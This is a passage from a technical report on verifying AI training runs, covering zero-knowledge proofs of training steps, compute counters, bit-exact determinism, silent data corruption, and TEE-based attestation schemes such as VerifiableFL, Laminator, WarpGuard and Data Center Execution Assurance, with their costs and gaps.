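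Storage also limits the sampling. The weights take up 810 gigabytes per step, and the plan is to keep those from the last 100 steps, or 81 terabytes. But a seed revealed at the end of training can select any step, so for a run of 100,000 steps the developer would have to keep about 81 petabytes or be able to recreate every step from occasional checkpoints. The verifier could instead freeze and sample the run in short windows, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that their error bound does not apply to that version.

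### The compute counter

The developer can add claims to the initial commitment, such as a maximum number of FLOP for the whole run. Each step proof then carries a running total:

total(t) = total(t−1) + FLOP in step t according to the specification

The proof also has to show that the total is no greater than the declared maximum. This takes one addition and one comparison per step, so it adds almost no computation.

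The counter works from the specification and does not measure what the GPUs did, so the verifier needs other ways to catch a developer who trained more than the specification implies. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues analyse four possibilities. A model with wider layers than declared would have weights that do not fit the committed Merkle tree, and one with more layers would produce gradients that do not match the specification. Extra steps would show up in the network anchor's count of exchanges between nodes. If the developer used α times the declared data, each random check of a step's input would expose this with a probability of 1 − 1/α, and *Q* checks would all miss it with a probability of α^(−*Q*). Two checks would catch a developer who used ten times the declared data 99% of the time, and 49 checks would do the same for one who used 10% more than declared. The researchers estimate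 that checking a compute limit in this way would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

The analysis does not cover compute the developer uses before the declared run or alongside it. The genesis proof shows one correct step from the initial weights, but not where those weights came from. A developer could commit to weights already trained for months and start the counter at zero. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues mention proof of the initial weights' origin as a later upgrade. In 2023, Shavit had suggested requiring every run to start from weights produced by a known random generator and a short seed, so that the verifier can recreate them.

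That rule would not stop a developer from swapping in the weights of a hidden run halfway through. The chain would contain one false step, and none of the hidden run's FLOP would enter the total. This seems too large a gap for a regulator with a compute threshold to leave to random sampling, so the regulator would probably require a proof of every step.

### Measured and estimated costs

Most of the cost figures are estimates for a system that does not exist.

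| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the training deterministic | 1.6% to 8.2% more time per step | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight H100s |
| Hashing during training | 0.5% to 1.5% | Estimate for optimised software |
| Proof of one full step | 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs, about $14,000 | Estimate |
| All challenges in a run | About $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million budget | Estimate |

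The measured overhead grew with the length of the text the model processed at once, from 1.6% at 2,048 tokens (word fragments) to 8.2% at 8,192. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues apply this range to Llama 3.1 405B, which is nearly 60 times larger than the model they tested and was trained on about 2,000 times as many GPUs. Their test divided the work among GPUs in only one way. Large runs often also split individual matrix multiplications among the GPUs in a server, and Nvidia's standard communication software does not add up the partial results in a fixed order when they are large. The settings that fix the order reduce bandwidth by 64% or 89%, and even the better one could add 6–10% to the time per step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose writing faster software for this case.

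For hashing, they report that a simpler program adds 1.6–3.3%, and they list the whole item among those that need testing on realistic workloads.

The $326,000 challenge plan includes 10,000 checks of single operations but only ten proofs of a full step. The miss probability of 4 × 10⁻⁵ assumes 1,000 sampled steps, and proving that many in full would cost about $14 million, so a verifier cannot get that miss probability for $326,000.

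A bigger uncertainty is whether the proofs will work at all. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass, in which the GPUs calculate the gradients, for a full language model in the GPU's own arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this the riskiest milestone and say a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol. Existing systems prove easier computations. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews one that proves fine-tuning steps that change only a small add-on to a model of 3 to 13 billion parameters. Each proof takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself, and the system must first convert the model's numbers into a form that suits the proof.

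One of the three authors has since applied for funding to continue the work. The application, Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols*, describes the most likely failure as finding only protocols that are robust but too expensive, or affordable but open to attack. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* treats zero-knowledge proofs as a "tentative plan B", behind replay in an isolated facility.

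### Why a replay must match to the last bit

Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and with some software the order depends on which part of the chip finishes first.

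Proof-of-learning could tolerate such differences, but hashes have to match exactly. An honest developer whose replay differed in a single bit would get a different Merkle root and fail the challenge. The whole run therefore has to be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same bits.

This requirement looks easier to meet than it did a few years ago. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites earlier work in which fixing the order of addition reduced the speed of matrix multiplication by about 20%. But *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes deterministic software for the whole training process "with minimal performance overhead", which the company wanted for its own debugging. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that running finished models on Nvidia GPUs was already deterministic unless the software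 used atomic functions, in which the order of addition can vary. For matrix multiplications split between GPUs, *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) presents software that adds the partial results in the same order however many GPUs share the work, although it was designed for inference and reinforcement learning, not pre-training.

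### Faults that look like cheating

Even deterministic software sometimes gives a different answer, because a faulty chip can produce a wrong result without reporting an error. This is called silent data corruption. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume one such event per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which takes about ten million GPU-hours, would have roughly 100 to 1,000 events.

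This estimate is rough because it relies on studies from Google and Meta, and *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) notes that the earlier studies of large fleets observed CPUs. It also cites reports that silent corruption caused 1.4% of the unexpected GPU interruptions in Llama 3's training and occurred every week or two in the training of Google's Gemini. Those reports suggest fewer events than the estimate does, but they include only those that somebody noticed.

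A corrupted number goes into the public chain like any other. If the verifier challenges that step, the replay gives the correct number, which does not match the published root, and the protocol treats the mismatch as a rejection. If the run has 100,000 steps and each event falls in a different one, between 0.1% and 1% of the steps will contain a fault. An honest developer who has to replay 1,000 steps in full would then expect one to ten failures. Even at the lower rate, the chance of no failures is about 37%.

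A usable protocol must therefore tolerate some mismatches, and a dishonest developer could try to disguise deliberate changes as faults. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues hope statistical tests could tell the two apart, since real faults should be random or follow known patterns of hardware failure, but nobody has designed such tests. The risk depends on the rule being enforced. A developer who disguised 1% of the steps could not hide much compute in them but might train on a small amount of forbidden data, and a splice would need only one tolerated mismatch.

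The developer could also catch the faults before they enter the record. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) injected faults into the training of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and found that detecting suspicious updates and recomputing the latest step could effectively limit the damage. But detectors still miss many faults. The detector in *TrainSDC* (2026) raised one false alarm in 1,628 normal steps but caught only 63% of the injected faults in one model and 71% in another. It did worst on faults that changed just ten numbers, catching about 42% of them. Monitoring training progress does not help much either, because the model's error on its training text can stay about the same while its weights drift away from their correct values (*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, 2025).

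### The same proof from any machine

Even if all these problems were solved and the developer produced a valid proof of step 41,200, the verifier could not tell whether GPU 7,003 helped compute that step.

A zero-knowledge proof has two inputs, a public statement *x* and private data *w* that makes the statement true. If machines A and B run the same proving program on the same *x* and *w*, they produce the same proof, or proofs that differ only in their random choices. The verifier sees *x* and the proof, and neither depends on which machine did the work, so no test can distinguish A's proof from B's, however strong the cryptography is.

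In the 2026 design, *x* contains the commitment, the training settings, the verifier's public key, the published chain and the network tags. The private data *w* contains the specification, the dataset, the weights, the intermediate results and the traffic between nodes. Neither includes a device key or an attestation report. If a rented cluster in another country computed step 41,200 and the developer copied the results, the proof would still be valid.

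The design depends on this neutrality, because the developer answers a challenge by re-running the step, possibly months later and on different GPUs, and can produce the proof on a separate cluster. Determinism removes any remaining traces of the original machine, because it is meant to make every suitable machine produce the same bits. At present the bits may still reveal the type of GPU, since different types add numbers in different orders, but this may change. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents software for one common kind of layer that produced identical bits on three generations of Nvidia GPUs.

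### A device key, a deadline or a witness

To tie the proof to a machine, GPU 7,003 could use its device key to sign the verifier's nonce, the step number and the Merkle root of the result. The signature is evidence that the GPU did the computation only if the software that controls the key signs nothing except results the GPU itself produced. Otherwise, an idle GPU could sign a root that another cluster had computed. The verifier therefore has to trust the measurement, the driver and the chipmaker, although Xia and colleagues count independence from the chipmaker among the main advantages of zero-knowledge proofs.

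In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) describe a system they built that signs a record of every training step and replays some steps at random. They tested it on models with up to 2 billion parameters, and it added at most 19% to the training time in their largest test. Much depends on the signer, a deliberately obscured program on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot copy, imitate or alter this program. The record has no device key, so a trainer who copied the program could sign records on any computer.

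A deadline would not rule out a distant machine. The proof itself is too slow for a timed test, because it takes about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs, while the training step takes about a second. The verifier could instead demand the Merkle root of the new weights within a second or two of choosing the batch. This would show that some cluster was fast enough and already had the model and the data. But the messages are short, and a signal takes only about 10 milliseconds to travel to a cluster 1,000 kilometres away and back, so a developer with two similar clusters could easily answer for one with the other. Deadlines would be more useful if the verifier challenged all the declared clusters at once, since one cluster could not do the work of two in the same second. Even then, the answers would show how much capacity the developer had, but not which machines provided it.

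The third option is to observe the hardware. The verifier can install a network tap on a known cable in a known building. The 2026 design relies on a network anchor because it gives the verifier a physical starting point that no proof can supply.

### Is the run bound to the physical cluster?

The procedure in the main text does not support the claim by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues that the genesis proof binds the committed procedure to "the physical cluster". The verifier's random choice of data shows the step took place after the commitment, and the proof shows it followed the specification, but any cluster with the initial weights and the dataset could have run the step.

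The technical appendices add one physical element. The appendix on the network anchor explains how to hash traffic and match it to the tensors, but it does not identify the nodes at either end of a cable. The formal definition of a valid run, in a later appendix, requires the genesis step to match a network tag:

genesis tag = F(K, traffic during the genesis step)

where F is a keyed hash function and K is a secret key. If the tap is genuine and sits where the verifier thinks it does, the tag ties the genesis step to traffic on that cable. It does not tie the step to the GPUs, because the nodes could be passing on data that other machines had computed.

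Another weakness is that, in the basic version, the tap and the developer's side hold the key K, but the verifier does not. This protects the developer's secrets, since a verifier with K could test guesses about the traffic. But a developer with K can calculate a correct tag for traffic that never crossed the cable. The tag is therefore useful evidence only if it reaches the verifier directly from the tap, through a channel the developer cannot write to. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume that the tap and its key are secure, and they explicitly exclude a compromised tap, or one that colludes with the developer, from their analysis.

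## Training records signed by a trusted processor

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a training step is correct, but not which machine ran it. Several research groups have instead started with a processor whose signature already identifies it, and extended what it signs to cover training. In their designs, a protected program runs or checks the training, hashes the input data and the resulting model, and has the processor sign the hashes. The signing processor is usually a CPU, though, while GPUs do nearly all the arithmetic in a large training run.

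### What a launch report leaves out

The measurement in an AMD attestation report stops when the virtual machine starts. According to Asad and colleagues, it typically covers the firmware, the Linux kernel, a small start-up disk loaded into memory, the kernel's start-up options and the initial state of the CPU. A training script loaded later does not change the measurement.

Even some inputs that a machine reads during startup can go unmeasured. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a security review of a WhatsApp feature that summarises messages inside TEEs on AMD CPUs and Nvidia GPUs. The system read some configuration files after the measurement, and an insider at Meta, WhatsApp's owner, could have used them to make it run malicious code. The measurement also omitted the tables that describe the machine's hardware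 to its operating system, and false tables could have given an attacker access to protected memory. In both cases the attestation would still have been valid. Meta fixed these flaws before launch.

The reviewers found 28 issues, eight of them serious, in a system whose builder wanted the attestation to work. A developer who wants to mislead a verifier could leave a gap like this on purpose. Training software has many places to leave such a gap, since the dataset path or the number of steps can easily come from a file that the machine reads after start-up.

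The processor can also sign during the run, which is called runtime attestation. Software in the virtual machine writes a record of a training step, hashes it together with the nonce and puts the result in the 64-byte field of a new report. The processor does not check the record, so a verifier has to rely on the launch measurement of the software that wrote it.

### VerifiableFL: a signed record for each task

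*VerifiableFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) applies runtime attestation to federated learning, in which several organisations train one model without sharing their data. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the changes to a central party, which averages them and sends out a new version for the next round.

Earlier systems ran this kind of training in TEEs and checked each participant's launch report. Guo and colleagues object that a launch report cannot show whether a participant skipped data cleaning in a later round, and that many TEE designs depend on keys held in protected memory. Researchers have repeatedly extracted such secrets through side channels, for example by observing memory access patterns. An attacker who obtains the key for an attested connection can impersonate the TEE and send any results.

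Guo and colleagues propose an alternative called an exclave. Outsiders may be able to read everything inside an exclave, but they cannot change it. The only secret is the signing key, which stays in the separate security processor. Each task, such as local training or averaging, runs in its own exclave and produces

record = signature(hash of the code, hashes of the named inputs, hashes of the named outputs)

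An auditor collects the records and links any two where an output hash in one matches an input hash in the other. The resulting graph leads from the datasets to the final model, and the auditor can use it to detect several kinds of cheating. Altered code has an unknown hash. If someone changes the model as it passes between two participants, the hashes no longer match and the graph is missing a link. If a participant skips a task, the graph has the wrong shape, and if a participant swaps the dataset between rounds, the dataset's hash changes. The auditor can make all of these checks without seeing the data.

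The same method could link the steps of a run in a data centre, since each step starts with the weights produced by the previous one. Unlike the 2026 zero-knowledge proposal, this would not require bit-exact training, because the exclave monitors the computation as it happens.

#### The prototype and its costs

Guo and colleagues tested the system on Microsoft's Azure cloud with four participants. For the language models, each participant had a confidential virtual machine with one H100. Training GPT-2 (124 million parameters) was less than 10% slower than on unprotected machines, compared with about 4% slower for a system that only put each participant in a confidential virtual machine. Across six small models, the highest overhead was under 12%.

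Creating and signing a record took 4 milliseconds, but hashing one gigabyte of data took 687 milliseconds. At that rate, a single processor would need more than nine minutes to hash the 810 gigabytes of weights in Llama 3.1 405B. A large run would have to divide the hashing among its nodes or move it to the GPUs. The auditor has much less work to do, and in a test with synthetic records from 100 participants over 1,000 rounds, checking the signatures and building the graph took 19 seconds.

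The prototype does not contain true exclaves. On AMD's current chips, a virtual machine protects its requests to the security processor with keys stored in its own memory, a kind of secret an exclave should not have. Removing those keys would require changing AMD's proprietary firmware. Guo and colleagues instead used a virtual TPM, a software imitation of a security chip that runs at the highest privilege level inside the virtual machine. *SoK* (2025), a study of confidential virtual machines in public clouds, points out that anyone who relies on Azure's virtual TPM must trust a closed-source Microsoft layer. Customers cannot reproduce that layer's measurement.

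GPUs also complicate the idea of an environment without secrets. The H100's driver keeps the keys for its encrypted session with the GPU in the virtual machine's memory. An attacker who could read that memory might use the keys to forge data returning from the GPU, and the exclave would then sign a record of a false result.

Guo and colleagues define a record as proof that at least one execution of the code produced the stated outputs. The records can therefore account for everything that went into the final model, but not for everything the hardware did. A missing record leaves a gap in the graph only if the final model depends on it, so the graph would not reveal a separate hidden run. The threat model also excludes advanced physical attacks, such as extracting the key from the security processor.

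### Laminator: one signature for a whole run

Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, start from model cards, the short documents in which developers describe a model's training data, accuracy and intended use. Readers normally have to take these descriptions on trust. Laminator produces signed evidence for individual entries, including one for training:

signature(hash of the model, hash of its architecture, hash of the dataset, hash of the training settings)

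The prototype uses Intel's SGX, a TEE that protects a single program, called an enclave, instead of a whole virtual machine. A tool called Gramine lets ordinary Python software run in the enclave and includes the hashes of the software's files in the measurement. The enclave can open only the files on a list, which closes much of the gap that launch measurements leave. But the list can also include files that Gramine does not check, so a verifier has to read the list.

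The enclave hashes the dataset while loading it into memory, so the machine's owner cannot substitute other data between the hashing and the training. After training, the enclave hashes the model and requests the signature. The verifier keeps a table of approved enclaves and the claims each may make, so an enclave approved for measuring accuracy cannot make a claim about training.

Signed claims can be linked if they contain the hash of the same dataset or model. One enclave might attest that a dataset has a certain proportion of women, another that a model was trained on that dataset, and a third that the model produced a particular answer. An outside certifier can add facts that no computation could establish, such as where the data came from, but the verifier then has to trust the certifier as well as the chipmaker.

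Duddu and colleagues trained six models with between 12,000 and 15 million parameters on an Intel server without a GPU. Producing the evidence added at most 0.32% to the training time, and signing it took 15 to 31 milliseconds. The baseline was training that already ran inside an enclave on a CPU, so these figures exclude the main slowdown, which comes from training in that setting. One text classifier with about two million parameters took two and a half days to train.

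Laminator signs once per run, so its evidence connects a dataset to a finished model but doesn't cover a particular step, such as step 41,200. Signing is fast enough to repeat at every step of a large run, where a step might take a second, but it is too slow for very short tasks. In one test, hashing and signing a single answer from the smallest model took about 40 times as long as producing the answer. Duddu and colleagues suggest that the enclave could create its own key at start-up, have the processor attest to that key once, and then sign each answer in software. This is much faster, but it puts a valuable secret, the signing key, back into the enclave's memory, which Guo and colleagues wanted to avoid.

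Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that a leaked attestation key would make the evidence worthless, and they leave that problem to the chipmakers. They also plan to support Nvidia's H100 GPU, which would make larger models practical. In the CPU version, the same chip does the arithmetic and signs the record, so the signature ties the record to the chip that did the work. Adding a GPU would break that connection unless the record also covered the GPU.

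### A CPU enclave that checks an untrusted GPU

Many GPUs still in use, such as Nvidia's A100, have no trusted execution environment (TEE). *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, published in September 2026, describes a design that works with these GPUs by trusting only the CPU. Earlier systems, such as GINN, had already used a CPU enclave to check samples of a GPU's work. The paper adds a careful analysis of how much cheating could still go undetected.

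It is meant for training with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the model. For two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible models, the guarantee is

Pr[model trained on D is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[model trained on D′ is in S] + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. The training program achieves this by clipping each example's gradient to a maximum length C and adding random noise to the sum. The noise makes the model less accurate, so a company has a motive to leave it out while still advertising the guarantee.

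The enclave keeps the official copy of the weights, the optimiser and the source of the noise. Each step then proceeds as follows.

1. The GPU computes the gradients for a batch that the enclave's random seed determines. It clips and averages them, and commits to the result by sending it to the enclave.
2. The enclave rejects the result if it is longer than C, apart from a tiny allowance for rounding.
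3. The enclave secretly decides, with probability *p*, whether to check the step. If so, it recomputes the gradient on the CPU and compares the two.
4. The enclave adds the noise and updates the weights. It also releases the random seed for the noise, so that the GPU can update its own copy.

The GPU has to commit to its results before the enclave chooses which steps to check, so a cheat cannot compute only those steps honestly. To avoid delays, training continues while the CPU works through a queue of checks. The enclave issues its certificate only after every check has passed.

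#### The chance of catching a false result

If the GPU falsifies *M* steps, the enclave catches at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴹ

For a run of 10,000 steps, this gives the following chances.

| False steps | Share of the run | 5% of steps checked | 10% checked | 15% checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 40% | 65% | 80% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 92% | 99.5% | 99.97% |
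| 100 | 1% | 99.4% | 99.997% | over 99.999% |

A GPU that falsifies 0.5% of its results would therefore almost certainly fail a 10% check, while one that falsifies 0.1% would escape about a third of the time. The chance of detection depends on the number of false steps, not on the length of the run. A run with 50 false steps among 100,000 is as likely to be caught as one with 50 among 10,000, although the enclave has to perform ten times as many checks.

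The researchers chose 50 steps as the point at which cheating starts to matter. They tried three ways of steering the private model towards one trained without noise, and placed the false steps where they expected them to have the most effect. With 50 false steps, the model's score improved by less than one point on five of six tasks and by 2.3 points on the sixth. This threshold assumes that the attacker wants a better model. By the researchers' worst-case calculation, an attacker who instead used the false steps to expose one person's data could weaken the privacy guarantee by a factor of hundreds.

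The enclave's control of the weights may be the most useful part of the design for a verifier concerned about hidden training. Under the zero-knowledge proposal, one false step is enough to swap in the weights of a hidden run. In this design, the GPU can submit only a gradient of limited length, so it would need many false steps to move the model far. Ordinary pre-training often limits the length of gradients too, so the same protection might work there.

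#### Small differences that add up

A GPU and a CPU round differently even when both compute correctly, so the enclave cannot require their results to match exactly. But a fixed tolerance would let someone cheat by pushing the model slightly in the same direction at every step without failing a check.

The enclave therefore keeps a running total of the differences it finds and stops the run if the total becomes too large. When a single difference is unusually large, the enclave repeats the calculation at higher precision. It accepts the GPU's result only if that result is close to the new one, and it allows only a limited number of these exceptions. The limits depend on both the CPU and the GPU, so a developer who switches to another type of GPU has to recalibrate them.

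For GPT-2, with 10% of steps checked, a cheat whose hidden pushes add up to more than 9.5 times C has at most a 5% chance of completing the run. In the researchers' tests, a push of length C had about the same effect as one fully forged step, so the tolerance gives a cheat the equivalent of nine or ten extra forged steps. If this is rounded to ten, the chance of catching an attack equivalent to 40 forged steps falls from 98.5% to 95.8%.

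#### How many GPUs one CPU can check

The test system had one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 GPU and an AMD confidential virtual machine with 64 virtual CPUs. The researchers fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, both small language models by current standards. Checking 10% of the steps added 4.4% to 14.9% to the training time. Running everything in the enclave would have taken 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as on the GPU.

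That ratio makes the design hard to scale. If the CPU takes nine times as long as the GPU to run the same step, it can recheck about one step in nine while keeping up with a single GPU. In a server with eight such GPUs, the same CPU could recheck only about one step in 72, and the chance of catching 50 false steps would fall from over 99% to about 50%. These figures are rough, but a faster GPU would make detection even less likely. A verifier could add more CPUs, or use a few attested GPUs to check the rest.

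### WarpGuard: following a program from the CPU to the GPU

Hashes of inputs and outputs show little about what the GPU did in between. A training program on the CPU launches a long series of kernels, small programs that run on the GPU. Even if the machine loaded the right software, a memory bug might let malicious input divert a kernel while it runs, or make the CPU launch the wrong one. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) records the path a program takes across the CPU and GPU.

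The general method is called control-flow attestation. Before the run, the verifier divides the program into blocks of instructions and lists the permitted jumps between them. During the run, added instructions log each block that the program enters, and the verifier compares the log with the list. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, so logging each thread separately would produce an enormous log. WarpGuard needs only one entry per group of 32 threads, called a warp, because the threads in a warp usually follow the same path.

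WarpGuard also records each kernel launch, with a hash of the kernel's instructions, the number of threads and the place in the CPU program that launched it. The verifier can compare these records with a policy for each place in the program. This would catch a developer swapping one approved kernel for another, which checking hashes against an approved list would not. The records might also help a verifier estimate how much arithmetic the GPU did, since this depends largely on which kernels ran and how many threads they used.

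Lindenmeier and colleagues designed WarpGuard for robots and similar devices. They assume that the attacker is an outsider who feeds the program malicious data, and they trust the operating system, the GPU driver and CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on GPUs. These assumptions suit such devices, but in a training cluster the developer under inspection controls all the trusted software, so a verifier would at least have to place that software inside a measured virtual machine. The GPU's log may also sit in memory that a hijacked kernel can overwrite before the CPU reads it.

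The prototype ran on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer, and detected an attack that diverted a GPU kernel. It collects the CPU's log but does not check it, and a person has to compare the kernel launches with the policy by hand. It does not cover kernels that frameworks such as PyTorch compile while a program runs. On eight inference models, logging only the start of each function reduced throughput by a factor of 1.9 to 6.9, and logging every block reduced it by a factor of 15.5 to 120. Most of the slowdown came from the general-purpose tools that insert the logging instructions, so tracing hardware in future GPUs could reduce it considerably.

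Guo and colleagues point out that two runs can follow the same execution path and still produce different models if their datasets differ. Identifying a training step would therefore require hashes of the data and weights as well as WarpGuard's log.

### An identified enclave and an anonymous GPU

In the September 2026 design, the GPU needs no device key, and the enclave accepts a correct gradient from any source. The developer could replace the GPU halfway through the run, or forward each batch to a rented cluster in another country, and still receive a valid certificate. The certificate identifies the enclave that held the weights and checked the samples, but not the GPU that computed the gradients.

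VerifiableFL comes closer to identifying the GPU, because its H100s can attest to their own identity. Its records list only code and data, but a designer could add the GPU's certificate and a hash of the encrypted session. The verifier would then have to inspect the training code, which developers often treat as a trade secret, to confirm that it sends the work to that GPU and accepts no results from elsewhere.

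Sealed computation, a proposal for inference, would keep the code secret. It relies on a small open-source program, which I will call the gatekeeper, running in the same protected environment as the secret workload.

1. The user encrypts the input so that the workload cannot read it without a key from the gatekeeper.
2. The gatekeeper cuts the workload off from the outside world. It then supplies the key and signs a statement with the time, the user's nonce and the identifiers of the chips it can see.
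3. The workload computes its answer and gives the gatekeeper a hash of it.
4. The gatekeeper restores the connection and signs a second statement with that hash.

The workload cannot read the input until the seal closes, and it commits to an answer before the seal opens, so no machine outside the seal can have helped. The signed statements give only an upper limit on the hardware used, because the workload might have run on the CPU alone or returned an answer prepared in advance. The gatekeeper would also need the GPU's signed attestation, since a dishonest host could supply a false identifier.

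For training, the verifier could choose a batch and encrypt it in the same way. This would suit federated learning, where a participant can train alone for a whole round. In a large cluster, the nodes exchange data throughout every step, so the seal would have to surround the whole cluster or open for each exchange. If it opened, a machine outside the declared cluster could compute GPU 7,003's share of the step and send it to node 17 along with the legitimate traffic. The enclave could still confirm that the result was correct and sign it, but the verifier would not know which GPU had computed it.

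## Data Center Execution Assurance: adding where the machine stands

A signed training record is only as trustworthy as the key that signed it, and the prover may own the building that houses the processor holding that key. In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers obtained signing keys from Intel processors and produced false attestation reports that passed verification. Intel replied in *TEE.fail* (2025) that physical attacks of this type remain out of scope for its products. AMD, whose processors were also affected, wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because its technology does not promise to resist physical attacks.

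Intel and AMD therefore leave physical protection to the data centre, but their attestation reports contain no evidence that a machine is in one. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, gives an example from Google Cloud. Google publishes the firmware that its confidential virtual machines load at startup, so anyone with a suitable Intel server could run it at home and obtain a report that looked like one from Google's data centre. According to the post, every blockchain network that relied on attestation and published a response to the 2025 findings either already restricted who could run a machine or started to do so.

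A custody endorsement would supply the missing evidence. It has to cover both possession and protection from tampering, since a company that owns a server can still fail to protect it, including from its own engineers.

### Two roots of trust

*Proof of Cloud*, by Filip Rezabek and colleagues, describes a design for such endorsements called Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA). Most of them work at Flashbots, a company that develops software for the Ethereum blockchain. The name DCEA comes from *TEE engineering Part 1*, a 2024 post on Flashbots' forum that called for open tools any hosting provider could set up.

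DCEA combines evidence from the chipmaker with evidence from the company that runs the data centre. The chipmaker's evidence is an ordinary attestation report, in this case from Intel's TDX, which protects whole virtual machines. The provider's evidence comes from a TPM, the kind of security chip in Parno's example. The cloud provider, not the TPM's maker, issues the TPM's certificate, and so vouches that the TPM is in a server in one of its data centres.

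The verifier then has to confirm that the report and the TPM belong to the same machine. A TPM records the loaded software in a set of registers, chaining the hashes much as AMD's launch measurement does. TDX keeps similar registers for each virtual machine and includes them in the signed report. If the virtual machine also has a virtual TPM, the two sets of registers record the same startup.

| What the virtual machine loaded | Virtual TPM registers | Field in the TDX report |
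|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 0 | MRTD |
| Firmware settings | 1 and 7 | RTMR 0 |
| Kernel, start-up disk and start-up options | 2 to 5 | RTMR 1 |
| Applications | 8 to 15 | RTMR 2 |

The values can't always be compared directly, because TDX combines measurements that a TPM keeps separate. In those cases, a program in the virtual machine can replay the TPM's event log, which lists each component, and recompute the values that TDX should have. AMD's reports contain only the measurement from launch, so DCEA does not currently work on AMD processors.

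### When the provider runs the host

In the usual cloud arrangement, the provider runs the virtual TPM and the hypervisor, the software on the server that starts and manages virtual machines. The verifier sends a nonce to the virtual machine, which requests a TDX report and a virtual TPM quote, a signed list of the TPM's registers. The verifier checks the signatures and certificates on both documents and compares the registers.

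A program inside the virtual machine can also do the comparison and send out only a yes or no. This protects the customer's privacy, because the TPM's certificate often contains the cloud region and zone. A verifier who has to locate a training cluster, however, would want that information.

The provider controls both the virtual TPM and the certificates in this arrangement, so it could falsify either. Rezabek and colleagues accept that the evidence therefore depends on the provider's honesty. They consider this reasonable because a provider caught cheating would lose more in reputation and future business than it could gain.

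### When the tenant runs the host

On a bare-metal server, the tenant rents the whole machine and installs its own hypervisor. This is closer to the situation of a regulator checking a developer, who may control all the software on the node. The provider still controls the building. DCEA uses the server's physical TPM to check the tenant's software.

1. When the server starts, an Intel feature called Trusted Execution Technology measures the hypervisor and the virtual TPM program into registers 17 and 18 of the physical TPM.
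2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key and seals it to those registers, which means that the key works only while they hold the approved values. If the tenant alters the hypervisor, the values change and the key stops working.
3. The physical TPM signs a hash of the virtual TPM's public key, using a key that the provider's certificate covers.
4. The virtual machine puts the hash of the same public key in its TDX report.
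5. The verifier checks the nonce, the certificates, the hash of the key and both sets of registers.

These steps connect the provider's certificate to the physical TPM, the physical TPM to the virtual one, and the virtual TPM to the report from the CPU.

Rezabek and colleagues define an ideal TEE that can truthfully report that it runs in the cloud, and formally prove that no observer could distinguish DCEA from it, even if an attacker controls the host software. The proof assumes that the attacker chooses in advance which parts to corrupt, that nobody tampers with the hardware, that the provider issues correct certificates, and that the signatures cannot be forged.

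### Identical servers

DCEA is mainly meant to prevent relay attacks. An attacker might run the virtual machine on a server at home and forward its TPM requests to a genuine cloud server. According to Rezabek and colleagues, the provider's certificate identifies the machine, and the matching registers establish that the virtual machine runs on it.

But they also point out that two servers with the same firmware, kernel and hypervisor have the same register values, so the match cannot distinguish a certified server from an identical one elsewhere. This matters for AI training because a large cluster may consist of thousands of identical nodes.

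The hash of the TPM key adds some protection, but the virtual machine learns the key through its host. A dishonest host on an uncertified server could connect the virtual machine to a virtual TPM on a certified server, and the virtual machine would then put the hash of the certified server's key in its report. To prevent this, the approved software on the certified server must block other machines from using its virtual TPM, so a verifier would have to inspect that software before approving it. Flashbots also suggests time limits on the answers, which would expose a long detour more easily than a short one.

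A simpler remedy would use the processor's identifier, which accompanies every TDX report. If the provider listed which processor belongs with which TPM, the verifier could check the pair directly. The provider would have to update the list when it replaced parts.

The identity of the TPM key also matters for counting machines, because if an operator copies a virtual machine together with its key, both copies can present the same identity. Rezabek and colleagues propose a public log of keys to expose such duplicates. On bare-metal servers with one confidential virtual machine each, the log should contain exactly one key per server.

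### Speed and availability

The researchers built a prototype on Google Cloud and ran each operation 500 times. A virtual TPM took about 0.3 seconds to produce a quote, and a physical one about 0.55 seconds. Comparing the registers took about 0.2 seconds. The TDX report took 0.05 seconds on Google Cloud, but 1.1 seconds on the researchers' own bare-metal server.

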